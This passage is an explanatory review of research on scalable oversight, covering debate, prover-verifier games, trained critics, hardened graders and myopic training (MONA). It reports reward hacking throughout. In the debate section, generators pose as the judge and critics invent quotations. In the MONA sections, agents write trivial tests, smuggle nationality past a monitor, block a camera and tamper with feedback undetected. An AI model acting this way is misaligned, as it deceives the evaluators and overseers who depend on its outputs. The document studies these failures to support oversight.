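
In debate, the evaluator needs to do less than Turner assumes. The judge doesn't have to detect every deceptive plan alone, as long as the opposing agent can find a reply that the judge will accept. When an argument is obfuscated, the opponent knows that something is wrong but can't find such a reply.

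### Good strategies without a good explanation

These designs involve no trade-off if the evaluator wins at equilibrium, so that no bad strategy can score higher than a good one. A stronger search then produces both higher scores and better results for people, as in the game of finding factors. The theorems apply only to particular kinds of problem and only when the players reach equilibrium, which may not happen in training.

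People lose the benefits of a good strategy when the generator can't justify it to the evaluator. Prover-estimator debate is explicitly designed with this tradeoff. If Alice knows the right answer but her only argument for it is unstable, the protocol rejects the argument because it can't distinguish it from a false one of the same form. In the three-plan example, a debate could raise the rating of plan B if Alice could explain why the plan works. If B depends on a pattern she has learned but can't put into words, the debate gives the judge no additional reason to choose it.

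Even when an explanation exists, an agent may need extra capacity to find and defend it, which Irving and colleagues acknowledged could make debate less competitive. But they suggested that training for debate might improve an agent's answers, because looking for counterarguments is a good way to think. They added that people might prefer not to act on answers that nobody can explain. If the delay was acceptable, waiting for agents that can explain those answers would preserve most of the value, so some of the loss might be temporary.

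Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know whether stability is necessary or only a feature of their protocol. They raise the possibility of requiring computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where a single error matters, and using prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Neither method would cover arguments in which every step matters but a computer can't check the steps, such as the case for a complicated engineering design that depends on expert judgement throughout. A proof that no practical evaluator could tell sound arguments of this kind from unsound ones would establish a fundamental trade-off for the strategies that depend on such arguments.

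## Experiments with trained generators and evaluators

Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to play simplified versions of these games. They usually compare these models with one trained only on whether its answers are correct, with no evaluator to convince. If both reach the same accuracy, having to convince the evaluator did not reduce accuracy on that task.

### The cost of a checkable answer

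Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, measured the trade-off most directly. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family, a large prover and a verifier pretrained with about a thousandth of the computing power. In each round they trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, then trained the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that it rated highly. The next round's verifier trained on both kinds of solution, so tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers stopped working.

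For comparison, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) trained another prover only to get the right final answer. This prover reached the highest accuracy, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

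The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to check as they were before training, but its accuracy rose only half as much as that of the prover trained on answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference in accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 per cent and the other prover's at 80 per cent. Because people wanted correct answers, the lower accuracy was a loss of true reward as well as measured reward.

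A rough calculation suggests that the loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of legibility on this task. Suppose checkers misjudge 10 per cent of legible solutions and 20 per cent of less legible ones. Out of 100 problems, the prover trained on answers gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and checkers accept 64 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. The helpful prover gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and checkers accept 54 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones. With the helpful prover, people therefore accept ten fewer right answers and just as many wrong ones. Legibility would be more useful if a model had learned to hide its mistakes, because mistakes are easier to hide in an unreadable solution.

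The game produced verifiers that were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack them. After the initial round, these attacks all failed within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable until the fourth round. However, a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round, and training against it produced accurate but hard-to-read solutions. The researchers suspected that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they had not tuned the training for every size. A stronger evaluator therefore doesn't automatically produce a better combination of accuracy and legibility.

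Kirchner and colleagues also thought they might have overstated the tax, because their prover had to solve the problem and convince the verifier in the same text. They suggested that one model could find the answer by any method and a second could turn its work into a readable proof.

Kim and Lee tried this with smaller models. They trained a solver, based on Llama 2 7B, only to answer correctly. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work to convince a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier without changing the answer. The translator lost reward for being convincing when the answer was wrong. The solver answered 57.0 per cent of test problems correctly, and the translated solutions were correct on 56.9 per cent. A prover trained in the ordinary game improved from the base model's 9.6 per cent to only 22.3 per cent.

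The tax almost disappears in these results, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations. They also acknowledge that their ordinary prover had no space to reason before writing its proof, which could explain much of its poor result.

Separating solving from justifying lets the solver use any strategy, provided that someone can justify the answer afterwards. The justification need not describe how the solver found the answer. This hardly matters for a mathematics problem, where a valid proof is enough, but a convincing justification of a business plan could leave a harmful effect hidden.

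### Debate with and without hidden information

Most early experiments on debate tested whether it helped judges reach the right verdict, without training the debaters. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a common design. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not. They argue for different answers to a question about it and can support their arguments with verified quotations. Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training from human feedback, where nobody argues against the model.

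In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate between strong language models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. But in a 2024 study led by Zachary Kenton, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage on the story questions also weakens when the judge can see the story. Some of the benefit apparently came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, rather than helping the judge assess an argument.

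In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) went further and trained the debaters. They again hid the story from the judge, whose accuracy rose as the debaters learned to win. An earlier attempt at such training had produced no significant improvement. But the experiment could not show whether debate preserves a generator's performance, because the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend instead of letting it look for a better one.

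Elasky and colleagues let a stronger model propose its own solution to a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge that could see the whole problem decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two.

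Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims rather than just summarising them. In the three pairings where it helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is more useful for training than fewer wrongful rejections would be, because approving a wrong solution rewards a bad strategy, while rejecting a correct one only withholds reward from a good strategy. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation of when debate helps as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

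Debate has also helped human judges in experiments without hidden information. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The researchers designed the experiment so that about half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it at about 50 per cent. In a version where several people cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

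AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instruction about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Human judges improved, but a judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time still rewards the wrong side in more than two debates out of five. Training can average out a judge's random mistakes, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic ones.

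### Debate as a training method

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate can preserve a generator's performance when its training depends on a weaker evaluator. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model replaces the human judges. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. One generator trained against this judge alone. In the debate version, the same model learned to play both the generator and a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the generator, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

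The researchers did not use the correct answers to train either version. They used those answers to measure accuracy and to train a third model, which showed how well the generator could do with a perfect evaluator.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the accuracy lost by replacing known answers with a weak judge. It still scored 2.6 points lower than perfect outcome training, which is unavailable when nobody knows the answers. Compared with the training developers could use without known answers, debate gave both more capability and less reward hacking. It took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each training batch improved the generator's solutions.

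The difference between debate and the judge alone was larger than their peak accuracies suggest. With the judge alone, accuracy soon fell while reward kept rising, and developers without known answers could not tell when to stop training. The generator had learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge, and did so in about 90 per cent of its solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. Under debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps, and the generator did not develop such tricks.

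But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. When the researchers let it write as much as it liked, it soon won almost every debate with long criticisms that swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to such exploitation unless developers restrict the players. They limited critiques to 150 words, which stopped the exploitation in this experiment but could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. This safeguard left the generator free to solve the problem however it liked, but gave the judge less help in assessing unusual solutions.

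The critic also came to ignore an instruction to confirm correct solutions, conceding often at first but rarely later, because conceding lost it reward. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the question. Letting the generator reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, bringing final accuracy close to that of the normal judge without a reply. This result differs from what Elasky and colleagues found for rebuttals between models they did not train, perhaps because training can reward a critic for bluffing.

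Two other attempted remedies failed. Showing the evaluator two solutions to compare made reward hacking happen faster. Requiring the generator to set out its solution in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell rapidly after the peak. This requirement restricted how the generator presented its work but did not make the evaluator any harder to fool, so it reduced performance without improving safety.

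A generator can improve even when its critic misleads the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, on easier mathematics problems, in which the generator became more accurate while the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they instructed the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the generator's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary critic. Perhaps the judge rejected too many solutions overall but still accepted correct ones more often than incorrect ones. Accurate verdicts are therefore not strictly necessary for good training, but a developer who saw only the rising performance might trust the judge too much.

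The more elaborate protocols have less experimental support. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in prover-estimator debate. They used questions about long texts and could verify the answers. They report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory's assumptions. Training may not have reached the equilibrium the theory assumes.

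### A critic that has to be right

A critic has less to gain from persuasion if something other than a judge's opinion decides whether its objection is valid. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, built a training method on this idea, for tasks where an answer must meet many requirements. A biography may contain 20 claims that all need to be true, and a program may have to handle countless different inputs. If R(s, a, c) is 1 when answer a to request s meets requirement c, and 0 otherwise, the generator's ideal reward is

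min over c of R(s, a, c).

An answer scores zero if it fails any requirement. Checking every requirement takes a lot of work for a biography and is impossible for most programs, so a critic names the one requirement the answer is most likely to fail, and an outside validator checks it. If the answer does fail it, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

For biographies, the validator checked claims against Wikipedia. The next table gives results for eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of correct claims.

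| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Factual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| General reward model | 21.0 | 10.0 | 0.677 |
| Checking every claim | 20.7 | 6.0 | 0.775 |
| Fixed critic with validator | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic with validator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |
| Critic with random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |

Checking every claim is the closest equivalent to plain outcome training. The generator trained against a critic did better on every measure than the one trained that way, and its training used about 48,000 checks instead of 342,000. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, it also scored higher, 0.889 against 0.867, but made slightly fewer correct claims per biography. On programming tasks, where the critic proposed test cases, the method beat training on a fixed set of tests by less than one point on average for each of two starting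 models. It used only 2,000 training problems, about 9 per cent of the available set. The gains in quality are modest, but there is no sign that training with an evaluator lowered the generator's performance.

The fixed critic's generator had the highest factual score in the table but wrote fewer correct claims than the untrained model. It had learned to avoid mistakes by saying less. A developer who wanted informative biographies would probably prefer the trained critic despite its slightly lower score. In programming, a fixed critic also became less effective as the generator adapted. The share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 per cent over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39 per cent.

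Researchers disagree about how much a critic needs to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that frozen critics gave results similar to or worse than no critic. They also cite experiments in which Gould and colleagues simulated training by generating many answers and critiques and selecting the most successful. Adding a critic improved accuracy there, but optimising the critic added little. Selecting among samples probably puts less pressure on a critic than thousands of training steps, so a fixed critic might seem adequate until the generator has trained long enough to learn how it responds.

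Wu and colleagues also measured how far each generator moved from its base policy. With the trained critic, factual accuracy rose steadily as the KL divergence increased. With the general reward model, the generator moved away without a corresponding gain. Moving far from the base policy was therefore harmless when the evaluator was reliable and could keep up with the generator, as one would expect if better evaluators push the frontier outwards. The random verdicts in the last row of the table left the generator slightly worse than no training, which shows how much depends on the evaluator's reliability.

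### Graders trained to resist cheating

Another proposal is to make the evaluator harder to fool before using it. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk given on behalf of the AI researcher Stephen McAleer, Noam Brown described a plan to spend heavily on training a grader to distinguish honest work from cheating, while a generator searched for the cheating most likely to fool it. Developers would check the grader's judgments against known answers, then use it throughout the training of other agents and to monitor them afterwards. McAleer argues that agents become more capable as companies spend more on reinforcement learning, so safety methods must improve with spending too.

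McAleer expected capable agents to outsmart smaller monitors, but Brown thought a weaker monitor might succeed because monitoring is easier than acting. Brown also pointed out that a grader could become very robust where the truth is known and remain unreliable where it isn't, so the plan depends on the robustness carrying over.

In one experiment, a small test of the idea, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, trained it until its accuracy fell below 20 per cent, and used its solutions to train the next verifier. Provers generally needed more training to break each new verifier, and some verifiers withstood all 8,000 steps. But verifiers trained this way did not always resist attacks by provers with different rewards, even on the same school mathematics problems. Human checkers also did not become noticeably better at judging the solutions, although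 the researchers say that this part of the study had design flaws.

In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), researchers trained general-purpose reward models on adversarial examples and used them to train Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model preferred the resulting policies to those trained with an ordinary reward model. The reward model with the most adversarial training did worse than the ordinary one on standard held-out data, but still produced a better policy. A developer who chose a reward model by its accuracy on ordinary examples could therefore pick the one that is easier to exploit.

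Policies trained with the hardened reward models also stayed closer to the base policy. The study interprets this as less reward hacking, which is plausible because the judge also preferred these policies. But a smaller distance alone could also mean that the hardened model discouraged useful novelty, since Wu and colleagues' generator improved while moving further away. Testing between these explanations would require identifying good but unusual answers and checking how the hardened model scored them.

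Researchers have extended the approach to other kinds of evaluator. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator to corrupt correct reasoning steps so that a step-by-step grader still accepts them. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in written grading criteria and repairs them before training starts. It contrasts this with hiding a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the generator never optimises the same list twice. Hiding criteria makes a faulty list harder to exploit but leaves the faults in place.

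Adversarial training can also improve a model's response to harmful requests. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to rephrase harmful and harmless requests and a defender to respond. A judge rewarded the defender for useful answers to harmless requests and for steering harmful ones towards safe information. The researchers did not give the attacker the opposite reward, because it could then have earned reward by making the defender write nonsense. They report that their defender, based on Qwen2.5 7B, resisted attacks better than the original model while keeping or improving its accuracy on ordinary tasks. They describe this as moving the Pareto frontier between safety and usefulness. However, the judge was told which requests were harmful, so the result is limited evidence about harm that an evaluator would fail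 to recognise.

### Tasks with known answers

Kirchner and colleagues needed known answers to reward their models, as did Kim and Lee, and McAleer's grader would need them too. Wu and colleagues needed a validator that could settle each objection. Kirchner and colleagues trained on only one dataset and did not test whether the skills transfer to tasks where nobody knows the answer.

Kenton and colleagues' debate training does not need known answers, so it is the closest of these experiments to the situation that matters most. But mathematics gives a critic something definite to point to, and the researchers warn that where correctness is a matter of judgement, a weak judge may find it much harder to recognise persuasive but unsound arguments. Another of their experiments suggests that a critic's knowledge alone won't solve this problem. They used correct answers to train a critic to convince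 the judge of the truth, and it improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when trained only to do that.

The choice of tasks also limits what the experiments can show about flexibility. A generator can find an unusual route to a known answer, but the researchers have already decided which answer counts as success. None of the tasks had an equivalent to AlphaGo's move 37. The generator also couldn't carry out a harmful plan over many steps in the outside world, where the damage might not appear in the final answer. The experiments measure how well different evaluators preserve accuracy. If a generator won with a strategy that neither its opponent nor the researchers could assess, the experiments could not show whether the evaluator had accepted an excellent idea or been deceived.

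## Experiments that replace outcomes with approval of each step

Farquhar and colleagues studied tasks in which an agent's early actions can corrupt the evaluation of its later ones. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), combines myopic training with approval feedback, so any credit for planning ahead has to come from the overseer.

### Foresight from the overseer

If an agent is in situation sᵢ at step i, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ that maximises

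E[r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …].

Here r is the measured reward for one step, and the sum continues to the end of the task. As before, γ is the discount on later rewards, and E is the average over everything that might happen. MONA drops the later rewards and adds the overseer's approval, so the agent maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves prospects for the rest of the task.

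The bookkeeping agent could change its report in March to hide losses it takes on in June. Suppose an honest report earns a reward of 1 in March and leads to 5 in June. The new format earns 0.9 in March, because the reviewer finds the change slightly odd, but leads to 20 in June. With no discounting, ordinary training favours the new format, because its total is 20.9 rather than 6. MONA counts only the March reward, so it favours the honest report, even though the reviewer doesn't know what the new format is for. If the reviewer had liked the new format and given it 1.1, MONA would have favoured it too.

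The paper's main theorem identifies what an agent has an incentive to control, meaning anything that would let it earn more if it could set that thing directly. The proof uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximising. In ordinary training, such paths run through every later situation and reward. With MONA, they reach only the situation the action immediately produces, the immediate reward and the approval. June's rewards don't count towards the March decision, so the agent has no incentive in March to set them up.

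The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a poor action sound promising. The theorem assumes that the approval doesn't depend on what happens later. Because it covers only what training rewards, it doesn't rule out a model that hacks its reward for another reason, such as a goal it acquired before this training.

Two further theorems concern capability. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect, a MONA agent does as well as that policy. Short-sighted training therefore doesn't by itself limit capability. But the best policy for a faulty reward may be a hack, and approval that perfectly predicts that reward would then reintroduce hacking.

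If the approval instead equals the reward a human expert would collect by taking over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it always picks the step that leaves the expert best placed to collect reward, which the expert may fail to do. Developers could repeat this, using each new agent as the next expert, but that would amount to policy iteration, a standard algorithm that converges on the highest measured reward. Each round would add capability but also bring back some of the incentives that MONA was supposed to remove.

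### When an agent can alter its feedback

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses the incentive to corrupt the approval itself, which MONA leaves in place. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other, and training uses the answer to adjust only the action it asked about.

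Suppose an agent can press a button that adds 10 to the next feedback it receives. The overseer rates working at 1 and pressing the button at 0. If the agent gets feedback on the action it takes, pressing gets 10 and working gets 1. Now suppose the feedback is decoupled, meaning that it rates an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes, and the agent presses the button half the time. Working then gets an average rating of 1 + 5 = 6 and pressing gets 0 + 5 = 5, so training still favours working. Uesato and colleagues proved that tampering has no effect on the average update if it adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. The proof doesn't cover selective tampering, such as persuading the overseer that pressing the button is a good idea.

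The experiments used a simulated world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the agent's feedback, so the agent can tamper with the feedback by moving the blocks. The approval ratings came from a neural network that had already learned the task from tamper-proof rewards. The network was not designed to penalise tampering.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
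|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with rewards the agent could alter | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Short-sighted training on approval removed most of the tampering by itself. The agents still moved blocks they came across while collecting apples, but didn't seek them out. Adding decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

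The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to tamper undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. Decoupled approval didn't need a detector, and the agent trained with it earned a true reward only about 7 per cent below that of the agent with secure rewards. But its overseer already knew how to do the task well, so the experiment gives little evidence about how much reward would be lost with a less capable overseer.

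### Tests that are easy to pass

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on language models, starting with a two-step coding task. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem. A fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not instructed to check whether they were thorough. The model being trained then wrote a program and received a reward based on how many of its own tests the program passed. The task represents work that people can't fully evaluate, where they rely partly on the AI to define success.

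The researchers trained the agent ten times with each method, using the same ratings at each step. The only difference was that ordinary training also gave the test-writing step credit for the program's later reward. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained the ordinary way was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. On one list-sorting problem, every test used a list that was already in order, and the program simply returned its input. This scored slightly better than a real solution because longer programs received a small penalty.

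The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on thorough tests that neither agent had seen. It therefore lost only on the score that training optimised, and people who wanted working programs were better off. The result also shows that rating each step isn't enough to prevent hacking. The ordinary agent received the same step ratings and still learned to hack, because training added its later rewards to them. Much of what researchers now call process supervision also combines step ratings with later rewards.

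In the interview with Filan, Lindner said that the rater probably gave broader tests higher scores, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that this was probably the main reason MONA didn't lead to trivial tests. If the rater had scored tests only on correctness, trivial and thorough ones would have done equally well, and the result would have depended on which kind the model tended to write before training. Lindner thought a slightly biased rater was a fair stand-in for a person who can't assess tests properly but finds ten identical ones strange.

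The researchers also had to make the agent worse before training by telling it to act as a bad programmer, because the original model was already too good at these problems to improve much. They believe this affected what the agent tried during training. In early versions of the task, the model rarely tried to hack, and both methods produced safe behaviour. In the final version, both agents tried multi-step hacks, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

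### Loan decisions without nationality

The second task required the agent to assess loan applications without considering nationality. The agent first summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The agent then read only the summary and accepted or rejected the application. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct label every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one lost 1, so an agent that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

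Over five training runs with each method, the MONA agent reached roughly this limit and the ordinary agent exceeded it. The forbidden information had got past the monitor, which almost never flagged a problem. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's reward dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

As in the coding task, MONA's lower score was the better result, because the researchers had defined the goal as a decision that ignored nationality. They also found that the monitor's penalty had little effect. In one experiment they accidentally reversed it, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still used nationality in its decisions without mentioning it explicitly. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

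MONA gave the agent no reward for including useful information in the summary, yet its decisions were about as good as they could be without using nationality. Lindner thought this was because the applications were short and the summaries could be any length, so the agent could repeat everything relevant. He would expect some loss with a long application and a strict word limit, and suggested also rating whether the summary contained everything needed for a decision. He thought stronger training might eventually teach a MONA agent to exploit accidental traces of nationality in its summaries.

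Another language-model task gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of cooperating but always returned to competitive bidding, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

### How far ahead to optimise

The researchers used a simpler environment to vary how far ahead the agent optimised. The agent pushes boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid monitored by a camera. People want it to push in one box, and the task ends when the camera detects a box going in. But the agent receives a reward of 1 for every box, minus 0.01 for each step, so it can earn more by blocking the camera and pushing in two. For example, an honest solution that took 8 steps would earn 0.92, while a hack that took 20 would earn 1.80.

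The optimisation horizon M is the number of steps whose rewards count towards the current decision. With M steps, the agent maximises

E[rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ rᴵ(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + γᴹ⁻¹ rᴵ(sᵢ₊ᴹ₋₁, aᵢ₊ᴹ₋₁) + rᴬ(sᵢ₊ᴹ₋₁, aᵢ₊ᴹ₋₁)].

The approval at the end stands in for everything after those M steps. Setting M to 1 gives MONA, and setting it to the length of the task gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Intermediate values let developers trade some of the overseer's control for more planning based on actual rewards.

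The researchers based approval on the reward they calculated an agent would go on to earn if it pushed in only one box. With accurate approval and M at 1, the agent behaved as intended. As M increased, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few steps and then from others. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, which narrowed the range of safe settings. Lindner estimated that horizons of roughly 5 to 15 steps still worked with noisy approval.

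Longer horizons were safe when the hack was more complicated. When the agent needed several boxes to block the camera, it could optimise further ahead before it discovered that blocking the camera was worthwhile. Developers using MONA on real work wouldn't know the length of the shortest hack, so they would have to guess and keep the horizon conservatively short.

In another test, the researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made it stop. MONA also affects which strategies an agent tries, so it could prevent a hack just by keeping the agent from encountering it. But this agent already knew the hack, so the change must have come from what training rewarded.

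The random errors were a fairly mild test of the overseer. Lindner expected dangerous hacks to be subtle enough that random approval would seldom lead an agent to one. He thought systematic errors, which the experiments didn't test, could be more serious because an overseer might consistently approve the first steps of a hack.

Farquhar and colleagues also give an example in which a longer horizon lowers the total reward. One path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, in that order, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent looking one step ahead chooses the first path and ends with a total of 91. An agent looking two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, chooses the second path and ends with −91. Similarly, a short horizon can't guarantee safety, since the first step of a long hack may look good on its own. The researchers think an agent is much less likely to find a harmful hack by accident than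 by optimising for it.

### How to decide what to approve

Approval can depend on outcomes to very different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct it, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally after the agent's action, and approves if the action would help.
2. The overseer estimates how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what the agent does next.
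3. The overseer asks a better forecaster for the estimate, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen.
4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and bases approval on the reward.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on the results.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer calculates approval from the rewards exactly as ordinary reinforcement learning would.

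The first method rules out any plan that the overseer couldn't complete. The second allows plans that the overseer can recognise as good but couldn't carry out, and Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases. The last amounts to ordinary outcome-based training. Developers can therefore trade safety for flexibility by lengthening the horizon or by letting approval depend more on results.

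Approval based on simulated outcomes can bring back reward hacking, as an experiment on the loan task shows. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the agent's approval. The agent couldn't coordinate with its own later behaviour, because the frozen copy made the decision. But it still learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to decide by nationality, even though the optimisation was short-sighted. A human overseer who finished the task could be steered in the same way without noticing.

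A prediction market can fail for a different reason. Traders might notice that the summary contained hidden information about nationality and predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the price was high. In the interview, Filan suggested that the danger comes from an overseer who can tell that a plan will succeed but not that it will succeed by harmful means. An overseer who doesn't foresee the high reward won't approve the preparations for a hack, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it.

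This is close to Ngo's objection that good forecasts bring back the incentives of outcome-based training. Lindner accepted that a plan to manipulate the overseer could earn the most approval, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps would usually look worse than honest work. Filan replied with the case of an AI that makes chemicals, one of which leaves its supervisor slightly woozy and more inclined to approve. If the supervisor imagines feeling good later and approves for that reason, each slightly stronger chemical earns more approval. Lindner had no answer to that case but doubted it was typical.

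A more ordinary case is an AI that delegates work to a company. The overseer might correctly predict that the company will make a profit but have no idea how. Lindner said that approving the decision for its expected profit would reintroduce the outcome reward through the approval. The overseer must therefore understand how a plan would work as well as how much it would achieve. This requirement closes the gap Filan described, but it also excludes good plans that the overseer can't understand.

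### A learned overseer

In the camera task, the overseer's approval came from a calculation that used the correct goal. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced that overseer with one that learned from examples. One model estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the difference between the two estimates.

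| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original paper. The third is Heath's best result with a learned overseer. It suggests that replacing a perfect overseer with an imperfect one kept the safety but removed most of the usefulness. However, the result comes from a single run, and Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents. Heath attributes the poor performance mainly to too little training and warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training might recover the lost capability or bring hacking back.

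The learned overseer was also trained on examples that showed which behaviour counted as hacking. The main claim for MONA is that it works when the overseer can't recognise a hack, and people may lack this information in the situations it is meant for. Even a long and successful run with this overseer would therefore only partly test that claim.

### What the overseer can follow

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, the agent sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem, although the penalty for longer programs discouraged this. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step as large as they can reliably evaluate, but too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. Lindner gave the example of reviewing a research agent's approach after an hour instead of scoring its results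 after a day. For a far more capable system, safe steps might have to be very short.

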